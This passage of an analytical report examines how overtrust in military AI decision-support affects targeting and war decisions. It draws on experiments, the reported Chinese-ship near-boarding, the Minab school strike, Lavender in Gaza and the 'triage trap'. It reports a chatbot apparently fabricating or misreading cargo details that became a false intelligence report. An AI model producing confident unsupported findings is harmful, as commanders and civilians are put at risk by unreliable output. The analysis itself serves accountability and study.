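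International policy has concentrated on automation bias. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce it. Draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 includes a similar provision. Kahn and colleagues link this emphasis partly to a general tendency to blame people less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. Training that only taught soldiers to doubt AI would be of little use to people like the Israeli participants, who already doubted it.

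### Why the results differ

The experiments gave participants different evidence to check the advice against, and different things to fall back on if they rejected it.

| Experiment | What participants could check | What rejecting the advice meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory of a brief image | Relying on that memory | They gave way in most disagreements |
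| Kahn and colleagues | A plane's visible features, with a guide | Keeping their first answer | Wrong advice misled about 8% of the time for cadets and 18% for the comparison group |
| *Black Box Warfare* | The intelligence provided, sometimes with more detail | Not approving the strike | They approved strikes more readily on human advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | Video of the scene | Trusting their own eyes | Labels had no measurable effect |

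People's ability to check the machine's answer explains much of the difference in how often they deferred to it. They deferred most often when they had only a fading memory to compare with the answer, and labels had no clear effect on people who could watch the scene. The same person could defer on one task and not on another.

The West Point figures come from rounds in which cadets could see every feature they needed. The researchers left out the harder rounds because participants could not have checked the advice. An analyst reviewing a name that software has picked from millions of phone records cannot see most of what the software processed. Cadets might follow wrong advice much more often in that job than they did in the rounds the researchers counted.

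The Israeli participants may have been wary because they had a safe alternative, since anyone who doubted a recommendation could decline to approve the strike. The ability to check the advice does not explain their wariness, because they could not visit the target to see who was there. In the robot experiments, the researchers deliberately removed the safe option by telling participants that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. If this explanation is right, soldiers' caution will depend partly on their orders, because declining a strike no longer feels safe in a unit that punishes missed targets.

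High stakes do not seem to be enough to make people cautious. Both the Israeli and the robot experiments asked people to imagine killing civilians by mistake. The Israeli participants became more averse to AI advice as the expected collateral damage rose, but participants in the robot experiments still deferred to the robot in most disagreements.

Expertise may also matter, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the task. The participants who deferred to the AI most were civilians, and they also had the hardest evidence to remember. Only the West Point study compared military and civilian participants on the same task, and its two groups differed in many other ways. Giving cadets the robot task would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Studies of officers' attitudes, such as Lushenko's on trust in AI for strategic deliberations, cannot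 settle it because people may not act as they say they would.

None of the experiments isolated the effect of time pressure. In the robot experiments, participants had unlimited time to give their first answer after the photographs disappeared. In the aircraft task, the researchers varied both the time limit and how much of the plane was visible, so either change could explain a difference between rounds.

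Participants also knew they were in a study, which gave them a reason to appear responsible. A reader of Schneier's post wondered whether this had made the Israeli participants more careful, given reports that operators in Gaza had approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Such caution could make AI advice look less influential than it is in practice, although the American civilians still followed a robot.

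Accounts of what happened in Gaza differ. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that the reported haste probably came from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. Both accounts are compatible with the Israeli experiments, since a soldier who prefers a human analyst's advice may still approve the software's targets under orders.

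### Months of routine use

Participants in the American and Australian experiments made only 10 or 12 decisions each, and the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. In both the robot and the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, and armed forces would be unlikely to keep a system that inaccurate. If a system is wrong once in 100 findings, an operator will review about 100 on average before finding the first mistake, and by then may no longer be checking carefully. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that automation bias is worst with consistently accurate systems, so these experiments may have underestimated it.

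Long use could also reduce trust. Operators who discover a system's mistakes may stop using it, as analysts in Somalia did with an early version of Maven. The robot and aircraft experiments could not show this effect, because participants never learned during the main task whether the advice had been right. Some units might therefore become complacent while others become averse to using the system, depending on which mistakes they notice.

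These experiments also reveal little about errors of omission. The robot always gave an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the aircraft task who received no advice had no opportunity to reconsider. To test for these errors, researchers would have to let people get used to a system's alerts, then leave a real threat unmarked and see whether they found it. Such errors matter for the alerts meant to protect civilians, because a crew that relies on software to spot children may stop looking for them.

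Participants decided alone, but a real target may pass through an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each of whom may assume that the others have checked it. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to study the effect of orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They also want to repeat their experiment with mid-career officers, non-commissioned officers and members of other services, who may respond differently from cadets in their early twenties.

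Some effects might take years to appear. Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make ethical judgements through lack of practice. Someone who has spent two years approving a machine's targets might find it harder to recognise one that should be refused. No experiment can expose volunteers to months of fear, exhaustion and the deaths of friends, but armed forces could learn something from their own records by comparing how long operators spend on each finding, and how many they reject, in their first and sixth months with a system.

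## How false information reaches commanders

Commanders seldom see exactly what decision-support software has produced. A finding usually reaches them in a report or briefing, after several people and programs have each left something out. They have to, because nobody who approves dozens of operations a day can read the raw intercepts behind every one, but what they leave out may include the reason to doubt the finding.

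Something like this seems to have happened twice in 2026, when US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship and when US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran. Journalists have made related claims about Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and not all of it suggests overtrust.

### From source data to order

Suppose the warehouse near the border held missiles five years ago, but a farmers' cooperative has since filled it with fertiliser. A military database still lists it as a missile store because nobody has checked the record since an analyst wrote it. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that US forces commonly relied on outdated imagery during operations. He added that the first imagery and intelligence about a target should be "just the start". Most old records are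 still right, so people can easily get out of the habit of checking them.

Software then combines the record with other data. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas describes how data from satellites, signals intelligence and other sources flowed into contractors' software during the war with Iran. AI tools such as Claude, Anthropic's large language model, sifted the data for potential targets. Combining sources can reveal things that no single source shows, but it can also hide where each piece of information came from.

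Suppose the odds that a warehouse holds missiles start at 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. Analysts then intercept a call that is nine times as likely if the missiles are there as if they are not, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. A blogger hears about the call and posts that the warehouse is full of missiles. If the software counts the post as a second, independent source of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, even though the post adds no new evidence.

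The analyst now has to put the software's output into words. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to report the uncertainty in their data or ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

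Some research on ordinary users supports this worry. Defense One (2026) describes a Wharton finding that people who use large language models spend less and less time checking the results. They rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots give people false confidence by flattering and agreeing with them. An analyst who already suspects the warehouse could be especially exposed, because a leading question may get an agreeable answer. But analysts may do better than people using chatbots at home, because they have supervisors and professional standards to meet.

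Next, a briefing officer shortens the report. The software gave the warehouse a score of 90 per cent, and the analyst wrote "probable missile store". The briefing officer's map shows it with the same red symbol as missile stores that agents have visited in person. Each change is small and saves the next person some time, but people further along cannot restore a caveat they never received. If the commander asks how many sources support the finding, the staff will say three, because they do not know that the blog post repeats the call.

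The commander has the most authority but the least evidence, and often very little time. To reopen the question, the commander might have to find the analyst, look at the photographs and order another satellite pass. Once aircraft are in the air, everyone in the room can see that a delay would use up fuel and lose surprise, but nobody can see that the target holds fertiliser.

The same handovers can also catch mistakes, because each one brings in someone who might question the information. This works only if the new person looks at the evidence. Extra signatures add little assurance if each person just checks that the previous one has signed.

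### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources familiar with the episode, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false".

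*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the sequence these people described. A special operations analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

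Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (2026). Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued on its voyage.

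CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the error. The public does not know which chatbot the analyst used or what the analyst asked it. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear components, or it may have misread a real item on the manifest, such as a pump with both civilian and nuclear uses. It may have attached a warning that the analyst deleted. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that the report did not mention it prominently.

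The source who called the report false also said that it "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement. A boarding might have led to shooting, or to an angry protest from Beijing and an embarrassed apology. The Maritime Executive expected that a boarding would have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate this incident and the strike on the school in Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to "potential AI-hallucination", meaning the chatbot may have made up the claim. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have seen classified material, but the letter cites public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's story.

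If CNN's sources are right, the analyst probably overtrusted the chatbot. Anyone in that job would know that others might act on a report of nuclear components, so the fact that the analyst sent it is fair evidence that the analyst believed it. Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It is unclear from the public account whether the analyst never opened the underlying intercepts or read them and preferred the chatbot's answer.

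The commanders' mistake was different, because they may not have known that AI was involved. They trusted a standard report from another part of their own military, which is normally reasonable. The analyst belonged to Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), while Central Command is responsible for US forces in the Middle East. The people planning the boarding may never have dealt with the analyst.

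Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers trust that format because someone once had to do the analysis before writing it up, but AI can now produce the format without the analysis. CNN also reported that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information, and its sources said similar errors had happened before.

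The last check did work, but perhaps only because the stakes were high. Senior officials will want to see the evidence for themselves when a plan involves boarding a ship that belongs to a nuclear power. They are much less likely to do so for one building on a list of a thousand.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

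Most accounts agree that the error began with old data. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said that Central Command relied on target coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. US forces believed that the site was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The information may have been out of date because Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea (New York Times, 2026).

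At least one person in the US system apparently knew about the school, but the information did not reach the people who chose the target. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: people missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and computer systems did not exchange information.

In July, CNN reported that senior officials had also received general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that they still added the targets to a strike list shortly before the war. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about the old intelligence, and that CNN's three sources said officials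 ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". So in this case the software may have correctly shown that the intelligence was in doubt, and people may have overridden the alerts.

The pace of the first day made it harder to check each target. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But staff do not have to check a target on the day they strike it, and someone could have checked a fixed site like the school weeks earlier. The time available depended on how long the target list had existed and how many people were reviewing it. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

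If just one record in 200 failed to show a change of use as serious as this one, a list of 1,000 targets would contain five such sites. The reviewers would not know which five, so they would have to check all 1,000. At half an hour per check, this would take 500 hours, or about 13 people working a 40-hour week. That is a small effort compared with the rest of the operation, so the US military could very likely have found the time.

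### Maven's disputed role in Minab

In March 2026, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the Iran campaign told Albergotti that people were responsible for the mistake behind a deadly strike on an Iranian school (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* (Particle.news) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said US forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike.

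Bloomberg later published a more specific account from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As EconoTimes summarises it, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. These people said some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

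The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates this account. Bloomberg's sources also blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its review by 23 October, and the sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November.

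The accounts are less contradictory than the headlines about humans and AI make them look. Maven could have recommended the school as a target because a record described it as a military site, and people could then have approved the recommendation without checking the record. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed in the war, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Software can work as programmed and still pass on a wrong record, which is dangerous if users think the software has checked it.

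Nothing published so far shows whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have started from the same wrong record and might have made the same mistake. But someone who spends hours on a target list has more chances to notice the date on a file or wonder about a playground in a photograph. A shorter list might also have left out the site.

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for Minab, since several news organisations reported it from people familiar with the investigation. Haste is the next best supported, if CNN's sources are right about "expediency". An official who knew the intelligence was years old and used it anyway also accepted a risk to other people's lives, perhaps without much idea of how large it was. Overtrust in Maven may have contributed, but the public evidence for it is a summary of what anonymous people said about some of their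 colleagues. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The legal duty to take those precautions applies whether the old record reached the commander through Maven or on paper.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg's September reporting, adds that Palantir upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

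These changes address a real weakness, but their value will depend on what the second review checks. A comparison with recent satellite images or a public map could reveal a school the database had missed. If the software only read the same database again, it would find the same wrong label. An extra warning would also achieve little if officials could bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones. There seem to be no published figures on how many outdated targets the new procedures have caught.

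Automatic verification could even make people less careful. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes "The AI already checked that" as one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centres. Automatic verification will make the phrase true more often, so an officer who hears it will have a better reason to stop checking.

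### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Minab, US staff apparently did not know that the target was a school, but in Gaza, according to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, personnel had evidence that Lavender made mistakes and still approved its suggestions. Keating summarises the magazine as claiming that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system in the early days of the war, although it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. According to other reports, an approval could take as little as 20 seconds.

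An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 names in an hour. Twenty seconds is enough time to read a name and a score, but not to listen to an intercepted call or check whether a phone has changed hands. Such a review could still stop an obvious mistake, such as a child's name on the list, but would rarely catch a plausible one. The harm would also depend on what the 10 per cent refers to, because an error rate is hard to interpret without the base rate.

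The Israeli military rejected this description in April 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about words, because a database that scores people can have much the same effect as a prediction. The important factual question is whether analysts did examine each target independently. Records of how long they spent on each name would help answer it, but the military has not published any.

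Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, blame the confidence levels that commanders accepted, not hasty analysts. By this account, the main decision was the minimum score, which someone chose before any analyst looked at a name.

The choice of a minimum score can matter a great deal. Suppose a system scores everyone in a city from 0 to 100, and a commander decides the minimum score for the target list.

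| Minimum score | Names on the list | Combatants | Other people | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80 | 3,000 | 2,650 | 350 | 12% |
| 70 | 6,000 | 4,750 | 1,250 | 21% |

When the commander lowers the minimum from 90 to 80, the list becomes three times as long and includes seven times as many people by mistake. The software and people's trust in it stay the same. A later investigator who found that 12 per cent of the names were wrong could easily blame a faulty algorithm or careless analysts, even though the commander had chosen that error rate.

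The accounts of haste and of thresholds can both be true, because a commander who tolerates a certain share of mistakes may also set a pace too fast for a long review of each name.

Commanders who used Lavender seem to have accepted a known risk rather than overtrusted the system, though the evidence for this is thin. If they knew of an error rate of about 10 per cent and continued, they did not overestimate the system. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the thresholds, the commanders' choice explains the errors better than the analysts' psychology does. In experiments, Israeli personnel trusted AI advice less than human advice, which also gives no reason to assume that the analysts were credulous. Overtrust would be more plausible if commanders had believed the error rate was far lower, or had never asked about it.

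The 10 per cent figure and the quick approvals concern Lavender's lists of people, not the buildings that Gospel proposes, so they should not be applied to Gospel. An analyst who reviews a building has to ask what it is used for now and who is inside, so mistakes are likely to resemble the one in Minab more than a case of mistaken identity. Gospel has no comparable public error rate. Reports about it mostly concern the number of targets, which does not by itself show whether anyone overtrusted the system, accepted a known risk or ran out of time.

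### The triage trap

In all these cases, people saw the target or finding and could have rejected it. Talbert is more concerned with options that never reach the commander. In what Talbert calls the "triage trap", AI determines which options a commander sees before the commander has weighed any alternatives, so even one with good judgment will not get to assess the options the AI leaves out.

Suppose software estimates a 45 per cent chance that a warehouse holds missiles, a 40 per cent chance that it holds fertiliser, and a 15 per cent chance that it is empty. The display shows only the most likely answer, so the commander sees a missile store, although that answer is probably wrong. Even a commander who is sceptical of AI would have no way of knowing that fertiliser was almost as likely.

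Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, in which a person can see the alternatives but gives too much weight to the system's recommendation. The Patriot crews who contributed to the loss of two friendly aircraft in 2003 showed automation bias when they trusted the system's classifications over contradictory human observations. In the triage trap, the contrary evidence would not have been on their screens.

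The distinction is less clear for errors of omission, which psychologists count as automation bias. An analyst who misses a real missile store because the software did not mark it has also failed to see an option. But the analyst has the photographs and could have searched them, while a commander who receives only a list of targets could not. The same omission can therefore be automation bias for the analyst and a triage trap for a commander two levels higher.

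Training in scepticism may help people who can see the alternatives, but it cannot help a commander weigh a possibility that the system never shows. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when a system must present competing explanations, other targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this takes longer.

The Chinese ship case partly fits this idea. If the analyst's report gave only one reading of the manifest, the commanders had no innocent reading to compare it with, though the analyst could have looked for one. Minab fits less well, because senior officials reportedly received warnings about the age of the data, and the analyst's note seems to have been lost between unconnected systems rather than ranked too low by an algorithm. Talbert uses Lavender as an illustration because strict time limits may have left reviewers with no real alternative to approval. Talbert acknowledges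 that the reporting is contested and says the argument does not depend on it.

Commanders have always depended on other people to choose what they see. A staff officer who prepares three options for a general has discarded dozens, sometimes for poor reasons, and Talbert accepts that this problem predates AI. AI could make it worse because it filters far more material and repeats the same omissions wherever it is used. A general who suspects that one staff officer always leaves out the cautious option can ask another officer, but two headquarters with the same software may both miss that option. AI could also help, since a program can record everything it discards, which staff officers rarely do.

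Showing more options also leaves less time to consider each one. If a commander had to consider three explanations for each of 1,000 targets in a day, the average time for each explanation would fall from 86 seconds to 29. Talbert recognises this and does not want to slow everything down. There may be no time to consider alternatives when defending against incoming missiles, but there usually is before a planned strike on a building, such as the Minab strike.

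There is little evidence yet of how often the triage trap occurs. Talbert's most detailed example comes from a training exercise in which an AI system monitored surveillance video from a hotel. A role-player in a simple disguise left by a side exit with lowered head. The system gave that video a low priority and promoted others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage only after another sensor suggested that the person had left, and then recognised the role-player's uneven walk. The analyst could recover the missing option because the footage still existed and the other sensor had prompted a search.

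An enemy can create such omissions on purpose. Talbert cites public reports of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which one side used decoy artillery and misleading movements to draw the other side's strikes away from its real weapons. The side that fell for the decoys reportedly lost about half its forces, though the reports give few details. Decoys are much older than AI, but an opponent who learns what a targeting system ranks highly can present it with many convincing decoys, and the commander may then see a full list that contains no real targets.

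## Decisions to go to war

A government deciding whether to go to war relies on forecasts as well as factual findings. Inspectors can eventually establish whether a neighbouring state moved missiles to the border, but until the fighting starts, nobody can check whether the government would win, how long the war would last or how many people would die. Overtrust in AI could distort any of these judgements.

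No public study has observed a cabinet using AI to decide whether to begin or join an armed conflict. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, acknowledge that such direct use is still speculative, though they think it is coming soon. AI already contributes indirectly through the intelligence that leaders receive, and companies have reportedly tested systems that predict attacks by adversaries. The false report about the Chinese ship is the closest known case, but it nearly led to a boarding, not to a deliberate choice of war. The evidence on how AI might affect that choice comes from theory, surveys, and experiments on people and language models.

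### When optimism rules out a settlement

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) uses this idea to explain why weapons that reduce a country's losses in war might also make war more likely. Because fighting brings losses, there is usually a range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. That range narrows as expected losses fall.

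Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each. State A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A can expect 50 units from fighting (60 minus 10), so it should accept any settlement that gives it at least 50. B can expect 30 (40 minus 10), so it should be willing to let A have up to 70. The table shows what happens if A's leaders overestimate what AI can do for them.

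| What A's leaders believe | Least they will accept | Settlements both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of winning, cost of 10 (correct) | 50 | 50 to 70 |
| 60% chance of winning, cost of 1 | 59 | 59 to 70 |
| 75% chance of winning, cost of 10 | 65 | 65 to 70 |
| 75% chance of winning, cost of 1 | 74 | None |

The real balance of forces is the same in every row. Either mistake alone leaves room for a settlement, but the two together leave none. They could easily occur together, because enthusiasm for AI can make victory look likely and the war look short and nearly bloodless.

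This assumes that B's leaders judge A's chances correctly. If they also believed that AI had raised A's chance of winning to 75 per cent, they would concede up to 85, and a settlement would again be possible. In this model, an inflated view of AI leads to war only if the other side does not share it.

An AI forecast could also make a contested judgement look like a calculation. Ministers can ask a general who expects an easy victory to explain why, but they may find it harder to challenge a classified system that puts the chance of victory at 75 per cent. There are also very few comparable wars to test such a forecast against. Researchers would need about 30 to have an 80 per cent chance of telling whether a government wins three-quarters of the wars that a system rates at 75 per cent, or only half.

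### Erskine and Miller's four complications

Erskine and Miller, who study international relations, group the likely effects of AI on these decisions into four "complications":

- **Displaced human judgement.** States try to predict each other's behaviour by assuming that people with human fears and restraint are in charge. An automated system might not understand a warning shot, so deterrence could fail and a conflict could escalate by accident.
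- **Automation bias and lost skills.** Leaders and their advisers may defer to a system's outputs and get less practice at using their own judgement.
- **Opacity.** A government that cannot explain how a system reached its conclusion may be unable to justify a war to its citizens or to other states, and it may be hard to hold anyone accountable if the war was wrong.
- **Changes to institutions.** AI may alter how a state deliberates and who reports to whom, and may worsen existing faults in its decision-making.

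Erskine and Miller argue that language models worsen automation bias. A language model writes as if it had weighed the evidence and reflected on the ethics, and a leader who takes this for real deliberation may defer to it more readily. The leader may also start to treat the model as able to bear responsibility, which makes it easier to avoid responsibility for a terrible choice.

Erskine and Miller don't think it is enough to keep a "human in the loop", as several nuclear-armed states have promised to do for decisions on nuclear weapons. A president might make the final decision and still do little more than endorse conclusions that nobody in the room can audit. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and each may develop its own AI systems, so a president could receive conflicting assessments during a crisis. Erskine and Miller see this as a further source of confusion. It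 could also be useful, because open disagreement between systems would at least show the president that the answer was uncertain, which a single merged recommendation might hide.

Part of their argument relies on the claim that language models cannot reason or exercise judgement, which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent results in mathematics. But the worry about deference does not depend on that claim, because even a model that reasons extremely well may have no good evidence about whether enemy soldiers will keep fighting.

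It is unclear how strong automation bias would be in a cabinet. In the experiments on military advice, people deferred most when they could not check the machine's answer, and a forecast of a future war is extremely hard to check. However, the Israeli personnel were wary of AI advice they could not check. Cabinets also tend to have days or weeks to decide, and they include people with reasons to object. The greater danger may be bias among the analysts who prepare the briefing, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

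### The just-war test of likely success

Just-war theory, a long tradition of thought about when war is morally permissible, includes a test of whether a war has a "reasonable prospect of success". War ruins so many innocent lives that even a state with a just cause should not start one it will probably lose. A related test for limited uses of force, such as a single missile strike, is how likely they are to escalate into open war. Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that these tests are less suited to AI than they seem, even though both concern probabilities.

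Renic begins with the case for AI, which is strong because people have a poor record of deciding when to go to war. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost. They have also gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts can also underestimate a defender. In 2022, many in Russia and the West expected Russian forces to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software that has no historical grievances and is under no social pressure to agree with colleagues might do better.

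Renic mainly objects that "success" has no common scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The chances of achieving these goals differ greatly, so a single percentage is meaningless until someone makes the political choice between them. Past wars are also poor training data if each had its own standard of success. Morale, will and luck help decide wars but are hard to record. One public ranking compares 145 militaries by equipment, money, geography and resources. A system that relied on such data could give a confident answer while leaving out what mattered most.

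Renic fears even more that AI will stop leaders from asking the right questions. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, measured progress by counting enemy dead, and underestimated the other side's willingness to keep fighting. In Libya in 2011, a good forecasting system would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory for NATO, but it might not have predicted the political collapse that followed. Leaders who trusted such a forecast only as much as its accuracy warranted could still make a bad decision, because they had asked too narrow a question.

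For limited strikes, Renic also warns of "action bias", a tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive when they might do better to stand still. A system that constantly shows leaders possible targets may encourage this habit.

These arguments are plausible, but Renic offers no evidence that leaders who use AI ask fewer questions than leaders who don't. The Vietnam example illustrates the error, but officials made it without AI. A careful government could ask its analysts for a separate forecast for each meaning of success, including the state of the country five years after the war, and software might make that easier.

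### What senior officers say they trust

Military officers advise governments on whether a war can be won, so their trust in AI can affect decisions to go to war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The sample was small, and the group was unusual because the US military will draw its future generals and admirals from officers like them. Most were between 36 and 55.

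Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which presents people with descriptions that vary in several ways at once and then estimates how much each feature affects their ratings. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army had adopted a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. The description randomly varied nine features:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
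- its purpose
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

Each officer rated nine such descriptions on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
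|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of the lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

The effect of civilian deaths was about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, and the other effects were all less than half a point. Where the technology operated and which other countries had it made no clear difference. Average trust was around 0.65 for many versions, a little above neutral. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, although one officer wrote that they distrusted autonomous systems without human oversight.

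Lushenko concludes that these officers do not defer to machines uncritically. The ratings show that officers distinguish between systems, but they are weak evidence about deference. The officers learned each system's precision and results from the description, so they had no opportunity to overestimate it. In a real decision, they would have to estimate both themselves, perhaps from a vendor's briefing.

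Stated trust also differs from reliance, and the officers received no advice to accept or reject. An officer who rates a system 2 out of 5 may still follow it when tired, or when a superior expects them to. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

Another problem with applying the results to decisions to go to war is that the scenario describes a technology in use after a war has begun, but Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decision-making in general. Lushenko did not ask officers whether they would trust a system's forecast that the United States would win. Lushenko expects the same considerations to matter at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who doubt this write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war, which would be very useful.

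### Fewer casualties and support for force

Research on drones gives a better idea of what happens when a technology promises a war with few casualties. In September 2014, 71 per cent of Americans favoured air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, but only 39 per cent favoured sending ground troops. Polls like this do not show why people prefer one option, so Walsh and Schulzke ran survey experiments. Participants read about a planned American attack, and the researchers randomly varied whether drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops would carry it out.

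In a conjoint experiment with a representative sample of Americans, people supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops. The difference was moderate, about as large as the effect of telling people that an attack was likely to succeed, and it appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. Support for drones did not differ significantly from support for piloted aircraft, which suggests that keeping troops off the ground mattered more than removing the pilot. Another experiment found that drones raised support partly because people expected fewer military casualties.

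Walsh and Schulzke found no evidence that drones create moral hazard in public support for war. Critics of drones had predicted that people might support attacks that would probably fail if failure would kill few Americans, but people remained hesitant about military action even when drones were available.

Participants whom the researchers had led to expect few civilian deaths later felt more regret and less satisfaction than those who had expected more, although the actual number of deaths was the same. A government that promises a precise, nearly bloodless war may therefore win some support at the start and lose it when the first pictures of dead civilians appear.

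These results suggest that a promise of fewer casualties makes force somewhat easier to support but does not remove people's other doubts. They apply only loosely to decision-support AI. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger, whereas targeting software protects soldiers only if it makes the war shorter or safer, which it may not do. The participants were also ordinary Americans, many of them recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Leaders have access to secret forecasts and may care either more or less about casualties than about losing.

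### How language models weigh intervention

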